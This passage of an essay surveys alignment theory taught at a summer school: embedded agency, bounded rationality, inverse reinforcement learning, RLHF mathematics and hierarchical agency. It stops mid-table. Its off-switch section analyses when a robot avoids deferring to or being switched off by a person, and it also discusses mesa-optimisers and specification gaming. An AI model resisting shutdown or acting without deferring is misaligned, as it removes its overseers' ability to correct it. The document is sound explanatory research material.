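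Joyce's own solution was to put separate requirements on beliefs. For example, an agent who thinks X is more likely than Y must also think "X or Z" is more likely than "Y or Z", whenever Z can't happen together with either X or Y. With a few more conditions of this kind, only one set of probabilities fits the agent's beliefs. Joyce also argued that beliefs shouldn't depend on the strength of desires. A Buddhist who no longer wants anything can still think that some events are unlikely. Richard Bradley got a unique answer another way, by letting agents have preferences about conditional statements such as "if it rains, the match is off".

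Demski drew nearly the opposite lesson, that neither probability nor value means much without the other. Joyce's answer seems better for people, because we can ask them what they believe and often check their answers against other evidence. It is harder to apply to an AI system. Researchers can ask a language model what it believes, but its answers are also behaviour shaped by training. They would need to find something inside the network that works like a belief, without relying on the system's choices to identify it.

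### Agents inside the world

Demski's second lecture covered several problems of embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. The attendee named only one, naturalised induction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the whole group of problems using two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, she is much smaller than her world, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

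Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI drops the programs that don't match its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI exactly, so AIXI is not one of the programs it considers, and it can't represent a world that contains itself.

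Emmy can't copy this method. A complete model of her world would have to include her, the model in her head, and that model's picture of itself, and she doesn't have room for all that. The true world is therefore not on her list of possible worlds. This undermines the standard account of learning, in which an agent starts with such a list and rules out worlds one by one.

A Bayesian agent can still make decent predictions when none of its hypotheses is true. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, its predictions will never do more than about 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities for a coin, a 60% or a 40% chance of heads, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent will keep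 swinging between the two, because heads will repeatedly get ahead by ten, which puts the odds at about 58 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and tails will repeatedly get ahead by ten, which makes the agent just as sure of the second.

One possible solution comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that an agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of one, and choose the action with the best worst-case expected value. A hypothesis could then be that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, which is true of the fair coin. The agent would buy a $1 ticket that pays $3 on heads, because it expects to gain at least 20 cents, but not one that pays $2.

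### Learning a world that includes yourself

Naturalised induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes yourself. Emmy's observations are experiences, such as seeing red, while her theories are about physical objects. She needs a bridging hypothesis to connect the two. A robot with a camera has to work out which object in its model is its camera, and learn that paint on the lens would change what it sees without changing the room. AIXI avoids the issue because its model of the world has a built-in place for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant weren't sure that a bridging hypothesis was the right approach, since babies don't seem to learn that way.

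Values raise a similar difficulty. If utility depends on a complete physical description of the universe, an agent has to know physics before it can know what it wants, and a new theory of physics could make its goals meaningless. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski returned to the Jeffrey-Bolker theory for an answer. In that theory, an agent can value an event such as "my friend is well" without a complete description of the underlying world.

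Kosoy agreed that the problem was real but thought this gave at most a hint of a solution, because Demski would still have to say what language describes the events and how their values change as the agent learns. Kosoy also thought utility functions could still work if they depended on high-level concepts such as people, with the agent learning the physics behind them later. Demski wondered whether any fixed set of concepts could capture human values, because people move between very different ways of seeing the world. Demski also worried that an agent focused on worst cases would avoid any unusual science experiment in case it destroyed the world. Kosoy replied that the agent wouldn't be completely uncertain about physics, since its starting beliefs could favour more detailed theories.

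### Self-reference

An agent that is part of the world can also make its own predictions false. Demski and Garrabrant compared this to drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and make sure it is wrong. Two rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face the same problem. Game theorists solve it by having each player choose every move a third of the time, but this gives the players their expectations without explaining how they could learn them.

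Knowing its own program can even make an agent get an easy choice wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its program, which it knows, spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. With enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

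The explanation starts with a statement S, "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If there is a proof of S, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10 and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, any system that can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true can also prove the statement. So there is a proof of S, and the agent acts on it by taking the $5.

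A related problem is that a Bayesian agent that is certain it will take the $5 cannot evaluate the $10, because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the $10, which is zero. People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant concluded that human decision-making involves something nobody has yet managed to write down.

### Successors and subsystems

Emmy can also improve herself or build more capable helpers. She has to trust a successor without predicting everything it will do, much as a driver plans a route but not every turn of the wheel. Löb's theorem makes this trust hard to justify too. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever, because it can always do it later.

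The successor also needs the right goal, and if Emmy can only write down a rough measure of what she wants, specification gaming becomes a danger. Quantilisation limits the damage. The agent starts with a set of actions that are safe on average, keeps the best-scoring fraction f, and picks an action from that fraction at random. If the measure is wrong by at most e on average across the whole set, it overestimates the chosen action by at most e/f on average. With e = 0.1, the limit is 1 when the agent picks from the top 10% and 10 when it picks from the top 1%, so aiming for higher scores brings greater risk. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilise.

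The remaining danger comes from Emmy's own parts. If she solves a hard problem by searching through many possible programs, she may end up with a mesa-optimiser, a program with its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant gave evolution as a real example. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, but it produced people, who want many other things and invented contraception to avoid reproducing.

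Testing can't rule this out completely. Suppose a program should only print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. As programs get longer, the longest such delay grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so in the worst case no realistic amount of testing is enough.

### Do these theories apply to neural networks?

The foundational frameworks of the 2025 school went beyond the subjects of Demski's lectures, and the organisers hoped they would clarify what alignment means where people and AI systems act together. They didn't name any theories of agency, so it is unclear whether embedded agency was still part of the course. Unlike in 2018, researchers could now compare such theories with capable neural networks.

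The obvious objection is that trained networks are nothing like the agents in these problems. The agent in the five-and-ten problem fails because it searches for proofs about its own program, which a language model doesn't normally do when it chooses. Shah's doubt that powerful systems would optimise an explicit utility function applies here too. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses money only if somebody exploits the inconsistency, and a network may never be exploited enough to become consistent.

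Demski and Garrabrant accepted much of this in advance. They did not expect future AI systems to consist of logical formulas, or to cause accidents by being bad at one of their puzzles. They worried that the basic concepts of agency stop working once the agent is part of its world, and that developers who rely on those concepts won't understand what they are building. They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They also doubted that making systems more capable would by itself clear up the confusion.

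Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory of agency, which seems to count against that last point. But people do not share evolution's "goal" of reproduction. So evolution is good evidence that a blind search can find a capable agent, but not that the agent will want what the search selected for. Training a neural network is also a search, because it adjusts the network until it scores well. The part of the theory about misaligned subsystems may therefore apply more directly to neural networks than to systems that engineers design by hand.

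AI systems that act on their own also resemble Emmy more than Alexei. A coding agent can edit files on the computer it runs on, help train its successor, and work with copies of itself. It may need to predict what those copies will do, and their choices will be closely related to its own. In these situations, the usual assumption that an agent is separate from its world is false. The agent may still handle them well, as people do with the $10.

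There is therefore a stronger case for using the theory to guide what researchers look for than to predict how a particular network will behave. Some of its assumptions can be tested. Researchers can offer a model many choices between gambles, check how often its preferences are circular, and see whether this happens less as models become more capable. If it does, the expected-utility agent is becoming a better description of them. Even perfectly consistent choices would not show how much of the behaviour comes from what the model believes and how much from what it values, a question from Demski's first lecture.

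## How does the taught theory of bounded rationality work?

Emmy, the embedded agent in Demski's second lecture, is much smaller than her world and can't think everything through. Daniel Braun's lecture at the same school presented a theory, developed with Pedro Ortega, of how such an agent should choose. In this theory, thinking uses resources, so the agent thinks only as much as is worthwhile.

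*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) assumes that an agent searches for the plan with the highest utility until something interrupts it. The agent never calculates its own effort, but an outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and effort. The paper rejects a simpler approach, in which the agent subtracts a penalty for thinking from each plan's utility and picks the best result. Utility minus a penalty is just another utility function, and finding its maximum is usually harder than the original problem. The agent would also have to subtract a penalty for that extra thinking, and so on without end.

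### The cost of narrowing down options

The theory starts with a simple kind of search. An agent draws options at random from a starting set B until it hits one in a target set A. If A makes up a fraction Pr(A|B) of the starting set, this takes 1/Pr(A|B) draws on average. Decision complexity, C(A|B), is the cost of narrowing B down to A. Ortega and colleagues required it to depend only on that fraction, to rise as the fraction shrinks, and to add up when the agent narrows its options in several steps. Only a logarithm does all this:

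C(A|B) = −(1/β) log Pr(A|B)

The number β sets how much utility a person loses for each unit of information used in making a choice, and a higher β means a smaller loss. With β = 1, the utility lost equals the information used, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Choosing one of eight restaurants uses log 8, or about 2.08 nats. Narrowing the list to the four Italian restaurants uses 0.69 nats, and choosing one of those uses another 1.39, which gives the same total.

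Often an agent ends up only leaning towards an option. Its prior p₀ gives the probability of each choice before it thinks, and p gives the probabilities afterwards. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far thinking has moved it:

D(p‖p₀) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

This is zero if nothing changes, and log 8 if the agent goes from no preference among eight restaurants to certainty about one. The agent then chooses p to maximise expected utility minus the price of the information:

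F(p) = Σₓ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

The theory takes the name "free energy" from a similar quantity in physics. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which applies the theory to consumer demand, treats the likeness as purely mathematical. It also covers an agent with a fixed limit on information instead of a penalty for using it, which leads to the same kind of solution.

To find the best p, define:

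p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all options, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for U(x) and substituting the result into F gives:

F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p‖p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best the agent can do.

### A choice between two options

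Suppose one option has a utility of 1, the other has a utility of 0, and the agent starts with no preference between them.

| β | Chance of the better option | Information cost in nats | Cost in utility | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

At β = 1, choosing the better option with certainty would deduct 0.69 from the agent's utility and leave only 0.31, which is worse than tossing a coin. The agent does best by thinking a little and being wrong about a quarter of the time. As β grows without limit, it becomes an expected-utility agent.

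The agent's choice also depends on the prior. If the agent would pick the better option only 10% of the time out of habit, it picks it 23% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3. The theory can therefore describe someone who keeps buying the same mediocre lunch because looking for a better one is too much trouble.

An agent can follow the formula without calculating any of these probabilities. It draws an option from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(β(U − U\*)), where U\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example with the even prior, it always accepts the better option, and at β = 1 it accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It needs about 1.5 draws on average and chooses the better option 73% of the time, matching the formula.

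The number of draws would be the same with a million options, as long as half were worth 1 and half were worth 0. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues with a million options of varying utility, the number the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, while each increase in effort brought a smaller gain. A perfectly rational agent would have to inspect all million options.

β can also be negative, in which case the formula favours bad outcomes. Ortega and colleagues used this to represent opponents and distrust of one's own beliefs. Many people would rather bet on a box with a known mix of black and white balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the unknown box contains either only winning balls or only losing ones, with equal probability. The bet has an expected value of 0.5, but at β = −1 its value, (1/β) log Z, is 0.38. This holds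 for both colours, so the person avoids the unknown box either way.

The theory's main weakness is the link between information and real effort. Finding one name among a thousand in random order takes about a thousand draws, but in an alphabetical list it takes about ten comparisons. The information cost is about 6.9 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how long either search takes. Ortega and Braun left the relation to computing time and memory for later work in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011). The choice of divergence is also not fixed. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) replaces the divergence with a wider family of information costs, which lead to different decisions.

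### From choices to preferences

Alignment researchers care about this theory because AI systems may have to infer people's goals from their behavior, and people make mistakes. With a uniform prior, the solution becomes the Boltzmann-rational rule, in which the probability of each option is proportional to exp(βU). *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cited Ortega and Braun's work as a theoretical reason to use this rule, which was already popular for practical reasons.

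The prior also helps with a problem in the Boltzmann rule. If someone likes driving and taking the bus equally, the rule predicts that they will drive half the time. If the bus company then paints half its buses blue and leaves the rest red, the rule treats the two colours as separate options and predicts that the person will drive only a third of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. In Ortega and Braun's theory, the two colours can share the bus's original prior probability, so the prediction stays at one half.

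Daniel Filan taught two versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The Bayesian version starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it after every action. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, or the reverse. The person then chooses coffee three times and tea once. With β = 1, the probability that the person prefers coffee rises to 88%. With β = 3, the same choices raise it to more than 99%, because the observer expects the person to make fewer mistakes.

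The calculation is easy for a choice of drink but hard for a long sequence of actions. To work out how likely a route is under each candidate reward, the observer has to solve a separate planning problem for that reward.

The maximum-entropy version begins with measurable features of behaviour, such as how often drivers use toll roads. Many probability distributions over routes would match the observed averages, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. This distribution is also exponential, with the probability of a route proportional to exp(w·f), where f lists the route's features and w gives their weights in the reward. If drivers use toll roads on 30% of trips but the current weights predict 50%, the researcher lowers the weight on tolls and tries again. This version works better in practice, mainly because the sums it needs are easier to approximate.

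### Teaching the machine, and letting people switch it off

Both versions treat the person as acting alone. But someone who likes coffee best, likes tea nearly as much and hates juice may drink coffee every day, and a robot watching them won't learn what to bring when the coffee runs out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a two-player game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Both players earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach, for instance by choosing tea once while the robot is watching, and the robot has a reason to learn. As the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person in this game can do worse by acting as they would alone than by teaching.

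Filan also taught the off-switch game, which uses a similar idea. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan directly, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting directly has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting has an expected value of 6 if the person always decides correctly, because they allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because it isn't sure what the person wants.

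The argument depends heavily on how often people make mistakes. If the person decides correctly with the same probability q for good and bad plans, waiting is worth 10q − 4, so the robot does better by acting directly when q is below 60%. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should wait only if the person is right at least 99% of the time. So the incentive to defer gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, even when its confidence is misplaced.

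*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the best choice depends on only five statistics. It described the original game's assumptions about error, including the Boltzmann rule, as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) explored how the robot may avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person, if that person lacks information the robot has.

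### People who plan in layers

Planning in layers, the subject of Filan's other lecture, is one way people depart from the Boltzmann rule. They rely on familiar routines and often don't consider every possible action. Someone crossing a city may choose between a taxi and walking without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if cycling would be fastest. If they take the taxi, an observer who assumes they compared all three options might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

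Cundy and Filan built a model in which people choose both single actions and routines according to the Boltzmann rule. The observer sees only the actions, so the method adds up the probabilities of every combination of routines that could have produced them.

They first tried it on a simulated taxi driver in a 5 × 5 grid. The driver earned 20 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 for each move, except moves into certain squares, of which there were up to five. The observer had to work out which squares those were from about 6.7 million possibilities. The driver used routines that were helpful but not ideal, like a real driver who finds a landmark by first going to their workplace next to it.

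After five trips, the method that allowed for routines still gave the true reward a high probability, while the probability from the standard Bayesian method had fallen toward zero. In a harder test, the observer did not know which routines the driver had. With the correct β, the method that allowed for routines gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method.

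These results show what can go wrong, but the simulated driver planned exactly as the new method assumed. The second experiment used thousands of games of Wikispeedia played by real people, who had to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan used a player's first few clicks to try to tell the target article from a random one that was equally far away. Guessing would be right half the time. The standard method averaged 62%, and adding routines for reaching well-known pages, such as the one on the United States, raised this to 66%.

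The best fit had about 150 such routines. Players seemed good at reaching those pages (β = 3) but much less reliable at choosing what to do overall (β = 0.4). The gain of four percentage points is real but modest, and an earlier method with hand-designed features still did better. The new method would also be hard to use outside games, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of routines.

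### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can't lead us to the right model of a person, even if we keep adding human habits to the model. They described a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a planner (not a probability) that turns any reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R) and has to work out both p and R.

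Any reward can explain any behaviour if we assume a strange enough way of planning. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Watching more games doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same moves. The ambiguity here is between what a person values and how good they are at getting it, whereas in Demski's first lecture it was between what an agent believes and what it values.

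Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
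- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the planner also gives a pair of about the same complexity. An AI system that chose this pair would work against everything the person wants.

They proved this for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. They didn't prove the other half of the argument, but it is plausible. They conjectured that any sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human biases. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

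Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of learning preferences. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too. The practical question is how few are enough and how accurate they have to be.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two assumptions. One was that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn their biases from those. The other was that the person is close to optimal. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who were, for example, short-sighted or overconfident. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an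 exact algorithm, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Others asked how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan were fairly hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person lead only to small errors in the inferred reward, and their simulations of several biases supported this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They expected that some error would always remain, because building a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology.

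These replies make the problem more manageable but don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It rules out learning preferences from behaviour without an assumption about how people plan, and each reply starts with such an assumption. The theorem gives little indication of how well a roughly correct assumption will work.

### The same formula in language models

Once engineers have used the Boltzmann rule to learn a reward from people's comparisons, they train the language model on that reward, and the formula with a prior appears again. Maximising the reward alone would push the model towards giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Engineers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They maximise:

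Σ π(y)r(y) − λ D(π‖π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is that probability in the reference model, r(y) is the reward, and λ is the size of the penalty. This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off with λ in place of 1/β, so the best model, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out, is:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Papers on language models usually write β for the penalty, which is the inverse of β in Braun's lecture.

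Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and its reward is 3 points higher than that of every other answer. With λ = 1, the trained model should give it 17% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 80%, and with no penalty the model always gives this answer.

The formula also explains why direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when engineers compare them. They can then apply the Boltzmann rule using only the language model's own probabilities.

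*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) applied the same mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the problem is the earlier choice between two options with an uneven prior. A model that starts out correct 20% of the time should reach 83% when 1/λ is 3.

Engineers chose to include the penalty, so the shared formula doesn't show that language models have limited time to think. A trained model also only comes close to the best solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) argues for treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Ortega and colleagues had already made the same connection for bounded agents, whose final choice probabilities have the form of a Bayesian update.

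### Models of human error in 2026

The Boltzmann rule remains the usual model of the people who rate a language model's answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends it as an approximation that captures the important fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Much recent work keeps the rule but lets β vary. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models with a different β for each rater or each type of question.

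*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for every comparison. A language model judge estimates how likely the rater's choice is to reflect a known bias. The higher the estimate, the lower β is and the less that choice affects the reward.

They tested the method on questions that tend to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model gave the right answer 42% of the time. Training with a fixed β cut this to about 2%, and training with a varying β raised it to 68%. Changing the value of the fixed β made almost no difference, which makes sense because it mostly rescales the rewards.

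Most of the improvement came from biases that the judge could recognise. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 kinds it identified more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four where its performance was near chance. The researchers had to decide in advance which answers counted as biased, so this method also rests on the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. Horter and colleagues acknowledged that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

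People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that watches someone learn, such as a film service whose customer is trying different genres. If the observer knows only that the person's choices become nearly optimal on average, it can learn which option is best but can't reliably learn how much better it is. If the person instead gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows β, it can also learn the options' relative values.

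So mistakes can show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If someone always chooses coffee over tea, we learn only that they prefer coffee. If they choose coffee 73% of the time at β = 1, we learn that they value it one unit more than tea, provided that their mistakes follow the rule.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether raters always have a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two sets of ratings of AI systems. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

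These inconsistencies are harder to fix than ordinary noise. A low β describes a rater whose errors average out over many answers, but these tended to go in one direction, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues thought many simple comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences. They were more worried about questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

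Researchers have also begun to use these methods to study the preferences of AI systems. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a Boltzmann rule with allowances for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions, and occasional choices that ignore value. It estimates these together with the language model's preferences, so that a planning failure is less likely to be mistaken for a strange goal. As with people, the results depend on which kinds of error the researchers allow for. But researchers can give a language model the same choice thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which makes it much easier than with people to check whether those assumptions predict behaviour in new situations.

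## What is hierarchical agency, and does it have a working theory?

Hierarchical agency is the most ambitious idea from the research group around the school, but it is unclear whether anyone has lectured on it there. The organisers' announcements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 don't mention it. The attendee's notes on the 2018 school cover hierarchical planning by a single agent, but not agents made of other agents. ACS announced hierarchical agency as one of its projects in 2022, before the third school, so a lecture on it seems more likely from then on.

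The organisers have since announced two related topics, complex systems in *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024) and theories of agency in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025). Kulveit was one of the speakers in 2025. A talk on hierarchical agency would have fitted either programme, and the school's archive of recordings should show whether there was one.

### Agents made of agents

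A firm consists of departments, which consist of people. We often predict what a firm will do by asking what it wants, for example when we expect it to cut prices because a rival is taking its customers. We predict what its employees will do in the same way.

Kulveit's test for an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the system is supposed to do, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit called something an agent if its description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is very short, while a physical description of the same cat would be enormously long.

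In hierarchical agency, the intentional stance works for at least two levels at once, the superagent and its subagents. A firm passes this test. A crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't, because we learn more about it from the plans of the people in it than from treating it as an agent. The test is a matter of degree. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, acknowledges that there is no satisfactory account yet of what makes a group a real superagent. Even a group with little influence over its members, such as a university's tea appreciation society, counts as a superagent.

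Kulveit's favourite example of what current theories miss is a cult whose members spend their days recruiting for it and approve of doing so. The members have lost some of their own agency to the group. A theory that compares utility functions can't express this loss, because the members' utility functions match the cult's aims almost perfectly, so there seems to be no conflict.

A superagent can also lose too much agency to its parts, and may weaken or fall apart when they stop cooperating, as in cancer. In a family that works well, both levels gain, because the family can act together and its members can do more than they could alone.

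### What a theory would need

Kulveit wants a formal theory with three properties:

- **The same type of object at every level.** If the members of a group are agents, the group must be an agent too. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this requirement.
- **Enough detail for real situations.** The theory should allow levels to have different beliefs, to come into conflict, and to gain agency at each other's expense. It should also allow one level to have goals about another, such as a firm that wants more loyal employees.
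- **Intentionality.** The objects should have something like beliefs and goals.

| Theory | Same type at every level? | Relations between levels | Beliefs and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Usually not; players and coalitions are different objects | Mostly covers agents on one level | Yes |
| Public and social choice | No; voters produce a decision or contract | From the parts to the whole | For the voters |
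| Markets and traders | Partly; prices can serve as a market's beliefs | Both directions, but only through trade | For the traders |
| Cartesian frames | Yes; it can divide an agent into smaller ones | Describes how actions combine | No |
| Active inference | Yes; everything is a kind of belief | Both directions | Yes, as beliefs |

Economists who study organisations use game theory to model relations between a firm and its managers, employees and contractors, as one reader pointed out to ACS in 2022. In a typical model of this kind, though, an owner offers a contract to a worker. The owner is a separate person with separate interests, so the game is between two people and the firm isn't a player.

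Public choice and social choice theory study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They can explain how employees' votes determine a firm's policy, but they can't easily explain what it means for the firm to want its employees to change.

Markets come closer, because traders set the prices and the prices then influence the traders. Some theories of bounded rationality model a single mind as a market in which many simple agents bet or bid against each other. Kulveit thought this was worth studying but that trading alone was too limited. People in a firm also advise each other and make private deals, and even a few deals outside a market can change how it behaves. Parts with few resources may also lose out completely in a pure market.

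Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. They represent what an agent can do but not what it wants, so they can't express a cult's wish for more devoted members.

### Why active inference looks promising

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the errors. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either change the prediction or act to make it come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that is very hard to change, so someone who strongly "predicts" being warm will put on a coat instead of accepting the cold.

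This lets a single probability distribution represent both beliefs and goals. If P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to outcome o, we can define its utility as:

U(o) = log P(o)

If the model gives being warm a probability of 90% and being cold 10%, the utility of being warm is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than that of being cold. Applying the Boltzmann rule to these utilities with β = 1 gives back 90% and 10%, so active inference is mathematically close to the theory in Braun's lecture. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018), which Braun co-wrote, extended that theory to systems of many decision-makers. According to the paper, the two theories interpret "free energy" differently and their formulas aren't identical.

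Kulveit liked active inference because it treats everything as the same type of object and lets influence run both up and down. But in 2024 he regarded it only as a good starting point and did not claim that ACS had a theory yet. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher working on similar questions, thought active inference lacked a way to describe goals that compete and bargain within one agent. In active inference, an agent's parts cooperate, while separate agents can act strategically, so the theory treats one level differently from the rest.

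### Kosoy's toy model

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Kulveit's post with a simple model of when a group counts as a single agent. It starts with one agent that chooses a decision d from a set D. The world is in some state w from a set W, and a known process G(d, w) gives the probability of each outcome o. To describe the agent as having intent, we need a belief ζ(d), which gives the probability of each state if the agent chooses d, and a utility function u. The value of a decision is then:

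V(d) = E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, w)

We can ascribe intent to a decision if some choice of ζ and u gives it a higher value than every other decision. A tie isn't enough, because a utility function that assigns everything the same value would then explain any decision.

For a group A, the model treats the members as one agent and everyone else as part of the world:

D(A) = all combinations of the members' decisions

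W(A) = all combinations of the outsiders' decisions and the states of W

The process G stays the same, so we can apply the same test to one person, a department or a whole firm.

Kosoy's example has two players who can each choose heads, choose tails, or flip a fair coin. Both flip. For player 1, this makes sense in a game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose player 1 wants a match and thinks the other player can predict a deliberate choice:

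| Player 1's decision | What player 1 expects player 2 to do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Choose tails | 0% |
| Tails | Choose heads | 0% |
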